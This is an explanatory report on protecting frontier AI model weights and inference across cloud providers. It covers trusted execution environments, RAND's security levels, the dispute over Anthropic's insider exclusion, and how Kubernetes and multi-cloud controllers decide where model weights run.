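# Securing and Verifying AI Model Weights and Inference Across Cloud Providers

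## Who owns, hosts and uses a frontier model in the cloud

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. In late 2026 the best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Training such a model produces its weights, which are numbers, up to a few trillion of them in the largest models. Inference means running the trained model on an input to produce an output. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, even without the developer's permission.

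Most developers run inference at least partly on machines that belong to someone else. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* describes cloud computing as a model of access in which customers specify the work and providers carry it out. Copies of the model weights, the developer's most valuable asset, are therefore stored in buildings the developer does not own, on machines administered by people it did not hire. The developer has to decide what evidence would show that those copies stay secret and unaltered, and whether that evidence still holds when the work moves to another provider.

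### The three parties

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes three parties to any inference. The model owner, usually the developer, holds the rights to the weights, although a company that has adapted a base model on its own data may own the adapted version. The user supplies the input and receives the output. The provider owns and operates the machines.

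The model's owner wants to hide the weights and the architecture, which is the order and layout of the mathematical operations that use the weights, from both the cloud provider and the user. The user wants to hide the inputs and outputs from the owner and the provider. The provider wants to host the work while assuring the other two that it cannot see their secrets, since a bank or a hospital may not buy the service otherwise.

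One company can hold several of these roles. Google owns Gemini and also operates the cloud that sells it. According to the Reuters story *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (Business Standard, 2026), Amazon and Google both host Claude, invest in Anthropic and compete directly with it. Anthropic warned investors that these relationships could create conflicts of interest. A developer in that position has reason to want technical protection for its weights as well as a contract.

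### Why encryption stops when the model starts

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Ordinary encryption works well for weights stored on a disk ("at rest") or crossing a network ("in transit"), but not for weights "in use", because a processor has to multiply and add the actual values of the weights and the input to produce an output. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on scrambled data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. Somebody therefore has to decrypt the weights before the model can run.

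When a service starts up, the software copies the model's weights from the server's main memory into the memory of the accelerator, the specialised chip that does the arithmetic (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026, *CLOAKLM*). The weights then stay readable there for a long time, until the service stops. Every pass through the model reads them without changing them. During training, by contrast, the weights change continuously and sit in a few tightly managed clusters. Because the weights on a serving machine don't change, a thief who can see into it can piece together partial captures taken at different times.

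elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* lists the layers of software that can ordinarily read a machine's memory: the operating system, the provider's administrative tools, and the hypervisor, which lets several virtual machines share one physical server. A system administrator or intruder who controls any of these layers can read or modify the data.

### Renting machines and buying inference

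A public cloud serves many customers from the provider's own data centres. A private cloud serves one organisation, often in that organisation's building. A hybrid cloud spreads work across both. These labels describe where the machines are and whom they serve, but not who operates them, which matters at least as much for the security of the weights.

When a model owner rents machines (infrastructure as a service), the provider supplies virtual machines, accelerators, storage and networks, and the owner installs its own serving software. In Jain and colleagues' description, the owner controls the virtual machine and everything inside it, while the provider controls the servers, the links between chips and the switches, which other tenants' traffic may also cross. The owner's engineers can read the weights, while users receive only outputs. The provider's staff may have no login to the virtual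 machine, but they control the systems beneath it and can reach its memory without further protection in place. They also run the control plane, the administrative layer that starts, stops, copies and reconfigures machines.

The alternative is inference as a service, in which the provider operates both the hardware and the serving software, and customers send requests through an API. Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry work this way. The customer never handles the weights. If an outside developer owns the model, that developer must place the weights in an environment run entirely by the provider, so it depends on the provider's internal controls much more than a renter does.

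A customer may find it hard to tell which arrangement it has bought, because Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells Claude in both forms through the same customer account. AWS operates Bedrock itself, while Anthropic operates the Claude Platform on AWS and handles the prompts customers send to it. When AWS (2026) launched the platform in May, it noted that customer data is processed outside the AWS security boundary.

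Some cloud providers also run machines on the customer's own premises. With its AI Factories, AWS installs and runs the equipment in a data centre where the customer provides the space and power. AWS chief executive Matt Garman likened the product to "a private AWS region", according to TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure*. This puts the weights in an odd position, because AWS still administers the machines, the model owner is somewhere else, and the user, from whom the owner also wants to hide the weights, controls the building.

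### Where the models run in late 2026

Claude has the widest spread across clouds and chips that any developer has documented. In April Anthropic (2026) called it the only frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and said that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs). Amazon says that most Bedrock inference runs on Trainium. The Azure version became generally available in June on NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GPUs, according to *NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GB300 Now Powers Anthropic's Claude Models on Microsoft Azure* (Mujtaba, 2026). In July AMD announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, a fourth chip family, from the first half of 2027. Tom's Hardware noted that the same press release gave the first official confirmation that Claude already runs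 on AMD chips.

Anthropic's October prospectus, which it filed to sell shares to the public, shows how widely it spreads its spending on machines. The sums below come from thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal, and from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

| Supplier | Main AI chip | Anthropic's spending commitment |
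|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | NVIDIA GPUs | up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 |
| Google | TPUs | $111 billion |
| AWS | Trainium | at least $110 billion, to April 2036 |
| Nscale and Lambda | NVIDIA GPUs | up to $86 billion, to 2033 and 2034 |
| Microsoft | NVIDIA GPUs | $31 billion |

The table omits some suppliers. The Wall Street Journal mentions other cloud deals, and thezvi puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, far more than the rows add up to. The contracts also cover computing in general and don't show which sites hold weights for serving customers and which are used for research. An outsider therefore cannot tell from these figures how many companies host Claude's production weights at any moment.

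Since December 2, the sites have also included customers' own buildings. Amazon announced Claude on AI Factories, with either Trainium or NVIDIA chips, in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, lists Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku as available, and Claude Fable as available in a limited number of regions. Interested customers include the Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras.

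Amazon said that Nitro, its own server hardware and firmware, gives "Zero Operator Access" on both kinds of chip, and that model providers cannot see customer content. Both statements are about protecting customers' data. On protecting Anthropic's weights, Amazon said only that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements, and it did not say what those requirements are. An outsider cannot tell from this what stops a determined customer from opening a rack.

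OpenAI's arrangements are less clear. AWS lists OpenAI models alongside Claude as available on premises through Bedrock but does not say which ones. They may include models whose weights OpenAI has already published, which no longer need to be kept secret. In October 2025, according to elsiejang1, OpenAI made deals with AMD and Broadcom to supplement its NVIDIA machines. In autumn 2026, Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google* reported that OpenAI planned to start using chips of its own design before the end of the year. It also cited an unnamed source who told Bloomberg that OpenAI intended to buy chips from Google.

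Google has the simplest case when Gemini runs in its own data centres. It designs the TPUs that run the model and sells access through its own cloud, so owner and provider are one company. It gives up that advantage when customers run Gemini on their own premises through Google Distributed Cloud, which has offered the model since 2025.

### Why developers use several providers

The most obvious reason is capacity. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April 2026, but new chips arrive slowly. The additional TPUs it ordered that month start to come online in 2027. Customers also compete with the developer's own researchers for machines. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of the year was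 for serving Claude's customers.

Price is another reason to use several suppliers. A buyer that can shift work between four chip families "negotiates very differently than one that can't", the analyst Patrick Moorhead said in remarks that Mint reprinted. Location matters too. Amazon's April agreement with Anthropic includes more inference capacity in Asia and Europe, and some customers must keep certain data in their country or even in their building. Anthropic also cites resilience, since a fault or shortage at one supplier doesn't have to stop the service. Finally, cloud providers bring in customers. According to Business Standard, 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google, which kept roughly 16 cents of every dollar in fees.

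Anthropic told investors that it manages all this as "a single, fungible pool", using software to send each task to the chips that are most productive for it. This flexibility took years to build, and the analysts Mint quotes doubt that smaller companies could afford it.

The chips and companies in this pool are not interchangeable for security, though, because the chips differ in the protections they contain and the companies differ in experience. elsiejang1 writes that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre in which they run. The Atlantic Council adds that newer, AI-focused clouds may lack the mature security operations of the big three, and that developers are tempted to put access ahead of security when computing power is scarce. It names no company, and a new provider may still be careful. But a developer that sends work wherever there is room needs a way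 to rule out places that are not secure enough.

### Confidentiality, integrity and provenance

What would the developer be ruling them out for? Three guarantees are at stake, and each can fail while the other two hold.

*Confidentiality* means that nobody outside the approved workload can read the weights, inputs or outputs. It fails if, for example, an administrator copies the weights from a running server. The owner cannot get the copy back, and the thief can run the model without restrictions, remove its safety training and adapt it for harmful purposes, all for a tiny fraction of what training cost.

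*Integrity* means that nobody has altered the weights, the code or the computation. Suppose an intruder replaces the weights with a version fine-tuned to leave a security hole whenever a user asks it to write login code. Nothing would have leaked, and the model would seem normal in most conversations.

*Provenance* is evidence of where weights or outputs came from and what anyone did to them. A provider that charges for a large model could answer some requests with a smaller, cheaper one under the same name and keep the difference. Even if the small model's weights were secret and exactly as its developer released them, the customer would not have received what it paid for and might have no easy way to notice.

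The main hardware defence against the first two failures is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read through normal means. The hardware also disables the debugging tools that would let an administrator watch or alter the program inside.

A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string of digits that a standard procedure computes from the software loaded into a TEE. Changing even one character of the software produces a different hash, so an owner who knows the hash of the approved version can recognise that version and reject any other.

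In attestation, the hardware signs a statement of those measurements with its own key. A remote party can check the signature and compare the measurements with the ones it expects before sending anything secret.

RAND, the research institute behind a widely used five-level scale for weight security, strongly recommends such hardware for the top two levels. But most inference still runs without it, according to Jain and colleagues, who put the added delay at roughly 10 to 20%.

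Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes how a developer might combine encryption and attestation to protect model weights. The weights stay encrypted in storage until a small, reviewed program, the loader, decrypts them and passes them to the accelerator. A key server checks the loader's attestation before giving it the decryption key. Most of the other serving software never handles decrypted weights, so a break-in there would not expose them. As of June 2025, however, the features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, and Anthropic wrote that in the meantime it would rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the physical data centre.

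## Whether the cloud provider counts as an attacker

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it would rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the physical data centre, which treats those companies as defenders. They are also very well placed to steal its model weights, because their executives can give orders to the people who run the machines. Whether a developer should plan for theft by its cloud provider depends on how dangerous or valuable the weights are and on which attackers the developer has promised to stop.

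### RAND's five security levels

Such promises usually use terms from a RAND (2024) report on securing model weights, which sorts attackers into five classes by their money, staff, time and existing infrastructure. Each of its security levels describes a system that can probably stop one class of attacker and all weaker ones. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including security staff from frontier AI companies and from national security agencies.

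| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups on routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
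| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but for SL5, the highest level, it requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. It describes the levels as rough benchmarks, not a compliance standard.

RAND also listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated how often each class of attacker would succeed against an average technology company with SL1 defences. It put the chance of bribing staff or otherwise winning their cooperation at below 20% for an amateur or a lone professional, but 60 to 80% for the SL3 class. These figures are rounded expert opinion, and the experts disagreed more about states than about criminals. A developer that trusts Amazon or Google as a company still has to worry about individual employees who might take a bribe.

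### What the levels ask of a cloud host

At SL1, the cloud provider is purely a security benefit. RAND lists the provider's data centre as the physical security measure for that level because a large cloud company guards its buildings better than a small developer would.

The requirements change at SL3, where weights in the cloud should sit on a network reserved for sensitive data. RAND gives AWS GovCloud as an example and explicitly rules out standard AWS. The machines that hold the weights should not do work for other organisations. No third-party service should have access to the weights, and any supplier whose employees could reach them needs security as good as the developer's own. Several people, including a senior executive, need to approve every new copy, even one for a new data centre, and at most 20 people should be able to make copies. This makes it harder for a developer to put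 its model wherever machines are available.

At SL4, the developer's hardware needs at least its own room. RAND suspected that standard cloud service could not meet the SL4 storage rules, though a "more boutique service" might. One of those rules physically limits all data leaving the protected machines, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is about 1.6 kilobytes per second, or very roughly 400 tokens (word fragments) per second. A busy commercial service produces far more, so it would have to split its machines into many separately capped groups. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such caps work at all and whether legitimate users could tolerate them.

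They agreed overwhelmingly about confidential computing, which SL4 requires once it is available. RAND considered the technology unready for production in mid-2024 and attached conditions to it:

- The TEE has to resist physical attacks, which the GPU versions of the time did not.
- The key that encrypts the weights has to originate inside the TEE and stay there.
- The TEE may run only signed code that somebody has audited beforehand, and that code may output nothing but the model's response.

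A cloud provider's own technician is the obvious person to mount a physical attack, so the first condition determines whether confidential computing protects the weights from the provider itself or only from the provider's software.

For SL5, RAND proposed keeping the weights either on a completely isolated network or in a machine-learning version of the hardware security module, a device that certificate authorities use to guard their most sensitive keys. The device would hold the whole model in a tamperproof case, and its hardware would prevent anyone from extracting it. RAND expected every production deployment to need these devices, but it knew of none and wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5. If they were built, it would matter much less who owned the data center, because the host could not open the devices holding the weights.

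RAND (2024) noted in its press release for the study that AI companies had not widely adopted any of its priority measures, including confidential computing, although all were feasible within a year.

### What has followed since 2024

Almost two years later, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) found in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a TEE in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. They also noted that the commercial threat models still leave out physical attacks, which researchers have since carried out on real machines. A product that leaves physical attacks out of its threat model doesn't meet RAND's first condition for SL4, however well it keeps administrators out.

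A second gap is that current chips cannot prevent somebody from combining individually approved operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues point to a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, in which the accelerator controls its own memory and checks the order of tasks without trusting the main processor. They warn developers to approach chip makers early, because such features take years to develop.

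This document is the first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. It thanks the security chiefs of several AI companies for their contributions but does not claim their endorsement. The draft puts the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", each confined to a single building, on a network with no connection to the outside world. Only reviewed and signed code runs there, and nobody may work interactively. Anyone who needs to move more data out than the enclave's narrow link allows has to carry it on encrypted drives.

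That design suits training and internal research, as the Task Force says. The Task Force mainly considers a developer whose models are so close to automating AI research that using them internally is worth more than selling access. The design offers little to a company that needs to serve millions of customers from three clouds.

Official standards are at an earlier stage. In July, the US standards agency NIST (2026) scheduled workshop talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a federal framework for AI data centre security. NIST has also drafted a guideline on the main threats to AI data centres and possible solutions.

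### Habryka's charge against Anthropic

Benchmarks don't commit a company to anything, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a voluntary commitment to match more dangerous capabilities with stronger safeguards. Its ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to leave a model "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic first applied the standard to Claude Opus 4. The standard covers attackers such as criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, internal employees and "corporate espionage teams".

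Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. He argued that Anthropic's promise to protect against corporate espionage teams must cover teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because they are corporations too.

Habryka argued that because customers can use Claude in many AWS and Google Cloud regions, copies of the weights probably sit in many ordinary data centres. He doubted that Anthropic has cameras in them, or access logs it could trust. A senior executive at either cloud provider could therefore send in a team and have somebody alter the logs, or quietly direct a new copy of Claude to a machine the team controls. He thought a competent team with unlimited physical access to just one site could extract the weights without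 too much difficulty.

The first and last steps are inferences. A region on a price list doesn't prove that a copy of the weights is stored there, because a provider can forward requests to another site. For the last step, extraction, Habryka relied on the design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Most of its requirements were not standard practice in data centres, and he took the paper's framing and timing as a sign that Anthropic's own hosts didn't meet them. That inference is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect, and he had not seen the machines.

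In a postscript, he also guessed, with much less confidence, that ordinary criminals might now be able to reach the weights, because he understood Microsoft's data centres to be substantially less secure than Amazon's or Google's. He offered no evidence for this beyond the companies' reputations.

### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applies ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments and had made no exceptions for clouds. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether he was confident that none of the hosts could extract the weights, even with high-level executive backing. Habryka reports that Clinton briefly answered that an amendment of 14 May had already dealt with the concern by excluding "sophisticated insiders" from the standard.

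Together, the two replies mean that Anthropic applies one standard everywhere and that the standard doesn't cover this attacker. Clinton did not say that an attack by a host would fail.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also called the scenario out of scope. He doubted that the cloud companies have teams dedicated to stealing from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft before AI became far more capable. His main worry about ASL-3 models was terrorists acting alone or in small groups. He thought security that keeps out most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat, and that a theft by Amazon would add little to it. He agreed to push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy.

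Habryka did not think the theft was likely either. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies has a corporate espionage team capable of it, and a roughly 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. The chance of a successful theft would be lower still, since an attempt could fail. He compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which executives went ahead with despite the consequences of getting caught.

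Another participant in the discussion objected that being able to stand next to a server doesn't mean having access to its data. The security firm NCC Group had examined AWS's Nitro system and found no gaps that would undermine the claim of zero operator access. The reply was that people with unlimited time and access to hardware have often broken into it. These positions are compatible, since Nitro may well stop a single rogue administrator, whereas in Habryka's scenario the company's own management organises the attack.

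### What the policy's words allow

The dispute over the word "insider" matters because the policy treats two kinds of insider differently. Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights. It put "sophisticated" insiders out of scope, meaning those who have persistent access to such systems or can request it for a limited time.

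Habryka reads "insider" as someone who works for Anthropic, or at most a contractor. The surrounding text supports this reading. The list of attackers names "internal employees" separately from corporate espionage teams. A separate passage on partners' environments requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the criteria there, and it would be odd for that passage to leave a host's entire management out of consideration.

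The definition itself supports Anthropic's reading, because it is based on access and doesn't mention an employer. A cloud engineer who can log in to a machine running Claude has access to a system that processes model weights. Under this reading, the promise about corporate espionage would still cover rival companies that don't host the model. Karnofsky cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, that he thought was closer to his usage. He also searched RAND's 2024 report, where the phrase "insider threats (e.g., company employees)" seemed to allow for people who aren't employees, but he conceded that nearly every other mention concerned employees alone.

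Habryka also estimated that Anthropic's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, but he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and said that most of the people who met the definition worked at Anthropic.

He then weakened his own case by saying that he had used "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorised to access the weights. He added that, even after asking around, he did not know why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights" instead. Very few people at a cloud provider have permission to access Claude's weights. If the exclusion covers only them, a technician who has access to the machine but no permission to access the weights is still an attacker Anthropic promised to withstand. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would find it quite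 difficult to steal the weights, but he was not confident.

So Anthropic can defend the exclusion as written, which covers many outsiders with a word that most readers would apply to staff. Or it can defend the narrower meaning Karnofsky had in mind, but then it needs evidence that its hosts' technicians could not take the weights, and it has published none for particular partners. Habryka's reading fits the document as a whole better, but the definition is loose enough that he has not proved a breach.

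Under Anthropic's own reading, the May amendment was a large change, but Anthropic describes it in its record of updates as "a minor revision" to a footnote. Before the amendment, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", a much smaller group than everyone with access to the machines.

### The policy that replaced it

Version 2.2 is no longer in force. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy required particular safeguards at each capability level, and that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective since 24 February, moves away from that structure and sets out recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of Anthropic's own safety plans, and regular risk reports with provisions for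 external review. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that the changes would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

The new policy has no separate section on hosting by partners, so readers who want to know whether Anthropic now counts its hosts as attackers have to look to the risk reports, which Anthropic may redact. It has fair reasons to do so, since a detailed account of a host's defences would also help a thief. External reviewers could help if Anthropic lets them see what it withholds from the public, but they would have to ask specifically about the host's executives. A report that Anthropic protects all its cloud deployments equally would leave Habryka's question unanswered, as Clinton did.

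### A facility built only for inference

RAND's most recent proposal, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), would move the model out of the general cloud. It describes SL5 facilities built solely to run trained models while protecting them from the most advanced states.

The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. An inference service can't be sealed completely, because prompts have to get in and answers have to get out, but a diode can ensure that the channel for incoming prompts never carries weights out. The outgoing channel needs another kind of control, and for this RAND relies on formally verified protocols for traffic between the parts. Formal verification mathematically proves that a component follows its specification in every case, whereas testing covers only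 the cases someone tries.

Such proofs are practical only for small, simple systems. RAND therefore limits the facility to the few features that inference needs and applies a "concept-to-circuit" method, which carries the security design from the overall plan down to the hardware. A general cloud, by contrast, runs many customers' software on shared equipment, and its engineers constantly change the software, so there is far more to verify and any proof would soon be out of date.

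RAND says that operators could build these centres today with proven technologies. Its 2024 verdict on SL5, which seems to conflict with this, was about internet-connected systems made from off-the-shelf products. The new design gives up much of the convenience of such systems by limiting connections, keeping its software fixed, and allowing few people into the building. It is still only a design, and RAND advises interested organisations to begin detailed engineering and prototypes.

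Fixed software would be especially hard for a commercial developer to work with, because it releases new models several times a year and adjusts its serving code between releases. Restricted entry slows repairs, and a developer could not shift ordinary customer traffic in and out of the centres as demand changes. RAND therefore recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments, where a customer may accept an older model and slower service in return for much stronger protection.

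Even a purpose-built centre has an operator whose staff could be bribed or ordered to steal the weights. RAND's 2024 measures for SL5 forbid anyone, including authorised staff, to work on the system alone, and require frequent inspections of every device for signs of tampering. These rules are much easier to enforce in one building with few visitors than across the dozens of sites where a large cloud company might run the same model.

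## How a controller chooses where a workload runs

A developer that serves a model from dozens of sites can't pick a machine by hand every time a server fails or demand rises, so it leaves the choice to a controller. A controller is software that compares a system's desired state with its actual state and acts to reduce the difference. Kubernetes' *Controllers* gives the example of a thermostat, which switches the heating on or off to bring a room closer to the temperature someone has set.

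Kubernetes is open-source software for running programs across a group of machines, and is the most widely used of its kind. In Kubernetes, each machine is called a node, and a group of nodes is called a cluster. The smallest unit it places is a pod, which is one or more programs that run together on the same node.

### From a request to a machine

The developer first declares what a pod needs, such as eight GPUs and a node in one of two permitted regions. The request goes to the API server, the part of the control plane that receives all such requests and records them in a database called etcd.

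The scheduler, which assigns pods to nodes, watches for pods that have no node yet. It first filters out every node that fails a hard requirement, such as a node with too few free GPUs or the wrong region label. A label is a short piece of text attached to a node, which the scheduler compares with the text in the request. If no node meets every requirement, the pod waits until one does.

The scheduler then scores the nodes that remain. According to Kubernetes' *Scheduling, Preemption and Eviction*, developers can give each preference a weight from 1 to 100, and the scheduler adds up the weights of the preferences that a node satisfies. It combines this sum with other scores, such as one for how evenly the work is spread. The node with the highest total gets the pod, and Kubernetes breaks ties at random.

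Finally, the scheduler sends its choice of node to the API server, a step called binding. The kubelet, an agent on that node, then starts the pod's programs, which load the data they need. For a model server, that data includes the weights, so the choice of node also determines where the weights go.

Other controllers keep checking the cluster after the scheduler places a pod. If a node dies, one of them requests a replacement pod, and the scheduler filters and scores the nodes again. A cluster may never reach a stable state, so Kubernetes may place a long-running service hundreds of times without human oversight.

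This repeated checking leaves a security gap because Kubernetes enforces the standard hard rule for choosing nodes, "requiredDuringSchedulingIgnoredDuringExecution", only when it places a pod. If an administrator later corrects a node's region from Germany to Singapore, a pod that had to stay in Germany keeps running on that node. To remove the pod automatically, the administrator must separately add a taint, a mark on a node that repels pods and, in its strictest form, evicts those already running.

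Developers can also write a rule as a preference by mistake. The scheduler then looks for a matching node but places the pod on another one if none is free. That is sensible for a rule about faster disks, but a security rule written this way stops working when matching nodes are scarce.

### Several clusters and several clouds

An ordinary scheduler works only within its own cluster, which usually runs on one provider. Spreading work across providers requires another controller above it, which picks a cluster and lets that cluster's scheduler choose the node.

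One such controller, Karmada, runs unmodified applications across several clusters and clouds. Huawei Cloud, the Chinese bank ICBC and several other companies started it in 2021, and CNCF (2023), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, later promoted it to the middle tier of its projects. An example in Karmada's *Propagation Policy* selects every AWS cluster outside the us-west-1 region. A model owner could list its approved clouds in a similarly short policy.

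Kueue, a queueing system for Kubernetes, decides when and where large jobs may start. Kueue's *Kubernetes-native Job Queueing* describes a central control plane that sends jobs to clusters in private and public clouds according to the resources available. The administrator gives the central cluster a quota, which should ideally equal the total quota of the clusters below it. A quota that is much too low leaves machines idle, while one that is much too high may cause Kueue to send out jobs that no cluster is likely to accept. A presentation at KubeCon India (2026) advertised this feature as "cross-region hardware hunting" because it sends AI jobs to another region as soon as GPUs or TPUs become free there.

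Companies with their own data centres use similar tools for cloud bursting, which means running work on their own machines until those are full and sending the overflow to a public cloud. In an example from Red Hat, when a pod is stuck waiting on the company's premises, an autoscaler starts up to four copies in the cloud. Red Hat's demonstration uses ordinary containers on the premises, which the company trusts, and confidential containers, which run inside a TEE, in Microsoft's Azure.

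With bursting, the controller decides where to run a workload when the operator has the least spare capacity. An error in the rules about eligible sites may go unnoticed for months, until high demand fills the approved machines.

### Placement as an optimisation problem

Anthropic's "single, fungible pool" of machines has to solve some version of the following problem. Number the workloads *i* and the sites *j*. Let *xᵢⱼ* be 1 if the controller puts workload *i* at site *j*, and 0 if it doesn't. The cost of doing so is *cᵢⱼ*. Workload *i* needs *rᵢ* servers, and site *j* has *Kⱼ* free. The eligibility matrix *e* contains a 1 wherever a workload may run at a site and a 0 wherever it may not. The controller then has to

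- minimise the total cost, Σᵢⱼ *cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ*
- place each workload exactly once: Σⱼ *xᵢⱼ* = 1 for every *i*
- stay within each site's capacity: Σᵢ *rᵢxᵢⱼ* ≤ *Kⱼ* for every *j*
- use only eligible sites: *xᵢⱼ* ≤ *eᵢⱼ* for every *i* and *j*.

Suppose a developer has three workloads. A closed model, whose weights are secret, needs 8 servers. A model adapted for a bank needs 6 and must stay in the private data centre under the bank's contract. An open model, whose weights anyone can download, needs 4. The new GPU cloud has no protection against its own administrators, so the closed model is not allowed to run there.

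| Site | Free servers | Price per server-hour | Closed model (8) | Bank's model (6) | Open model (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data centre | 10 | $20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Large public cloud | 12 | $32 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New GPU cloud | 12 | $24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bank's model has to run in the private data centre, which costs 6 × $20 = $120 an hour. That leaves 4 servers there, too few for the closed model but exactly enough for the open one, which costs 4 × $20 = $80 an hour. The closed model goes to the large public cloud for 8 × $32 = $256 an hour. The total is $456 an hour, and no permitted arrangement is cheaper.

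The Kubernetes scheduler places one pod at a time instead of solving the whole problem at once. It applies the last two constraints as filters and uses scores in place of cost. If the closed model arrived first and price decided the score, it would take 8 of the 10 private servers, and the bank's model would have to wait. A multi-cloud operator can write a better solver, but that solver still needs a source for its eligibility matrix.

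### One false label

If someone at the new GPU cloud labels its servers as having the required protection, the 0 for the closed model becomes a 1, even though the machines haven't changed. The controller then calculates that running the closed model there costs 8 × $24 = $192, which lowers the total to $392. The operator's dashboard shows a saving of $64 an hour. The software has worked correctly, but it has sent the secret weights to the one site that was never supposed to have them.

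If the new cloud charged $33 instead of $24, the same false label would have no effect, because the large public cloud would still be cheaper. The error would remain in the matrix and could affect placement later, if the new cloud's price fell or the large cloud filled up. Testing where workloads run today therefore doesn't show that the labels are right.

The opposite mistake, wrongly marking the large public cloud as ineligible for the closed model, is much easier to notice. No arrangement then fits all three workloads, so one fails to start and an engineer investigates. An error that permits too much causes no such failure. It also tends to benefit the provider, which becomes eligible for more work by overstating its security.

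### Where the ones and zeros come from

Many of the rules come from contracts. A licence may name the sites where a partner can keep a developer's weights, and a customer may require its workload to run in its own building. Other rules come from security standards. For example, RAND advises that at SL3, machines holding weights should do no work for other organisations, which becomes a rule reserving certain nodes for one workload.

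Data-protection law also affects where workloads run. In *Secure Kubernetes Workload Deployment with Automated Enforcement of Cluster-Defined Policies*, Rossi, Facchinetti and colleagues cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act. Neither law completely bans moving data abroad, but companies often keep data in its original jurisdiction as a precaution. Red Hat also cites the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers financial firms and, according to Red Hat, extends to data in use. These laws protect customers' data and have little to do with model weights. They can even make the weights harder to keep secret, because a developer that must process German prompts in Germany has to put a copy of its model there.

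Export controls can apply to the weights themselves. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule. A controller enforcing the rule would have needed the nationality of each site's owner as well as the site's country.

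A newer US rule, from November 2026, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. To tell whether the rule applies, the operator needs to know who its customers are and how much of the site's capacity each of them uses, because a label giving the machine's country isn't enough.

Such rules change at short notice, so it helps to keep them in one central policy that lawyers can read. The company also needs accurate facts about each machine, however carefully it encodes the law.

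### NIST's attempt to tie labels to hardware

NIST has built a prototype that takes some of those facts from hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022, IR 8320B) describes five stages, numbered 0 to 4. The team included engineers from Intel, IBM and Red Hat. An earlier report in the same series, IR 8320A, covers the first three stages in more detail.

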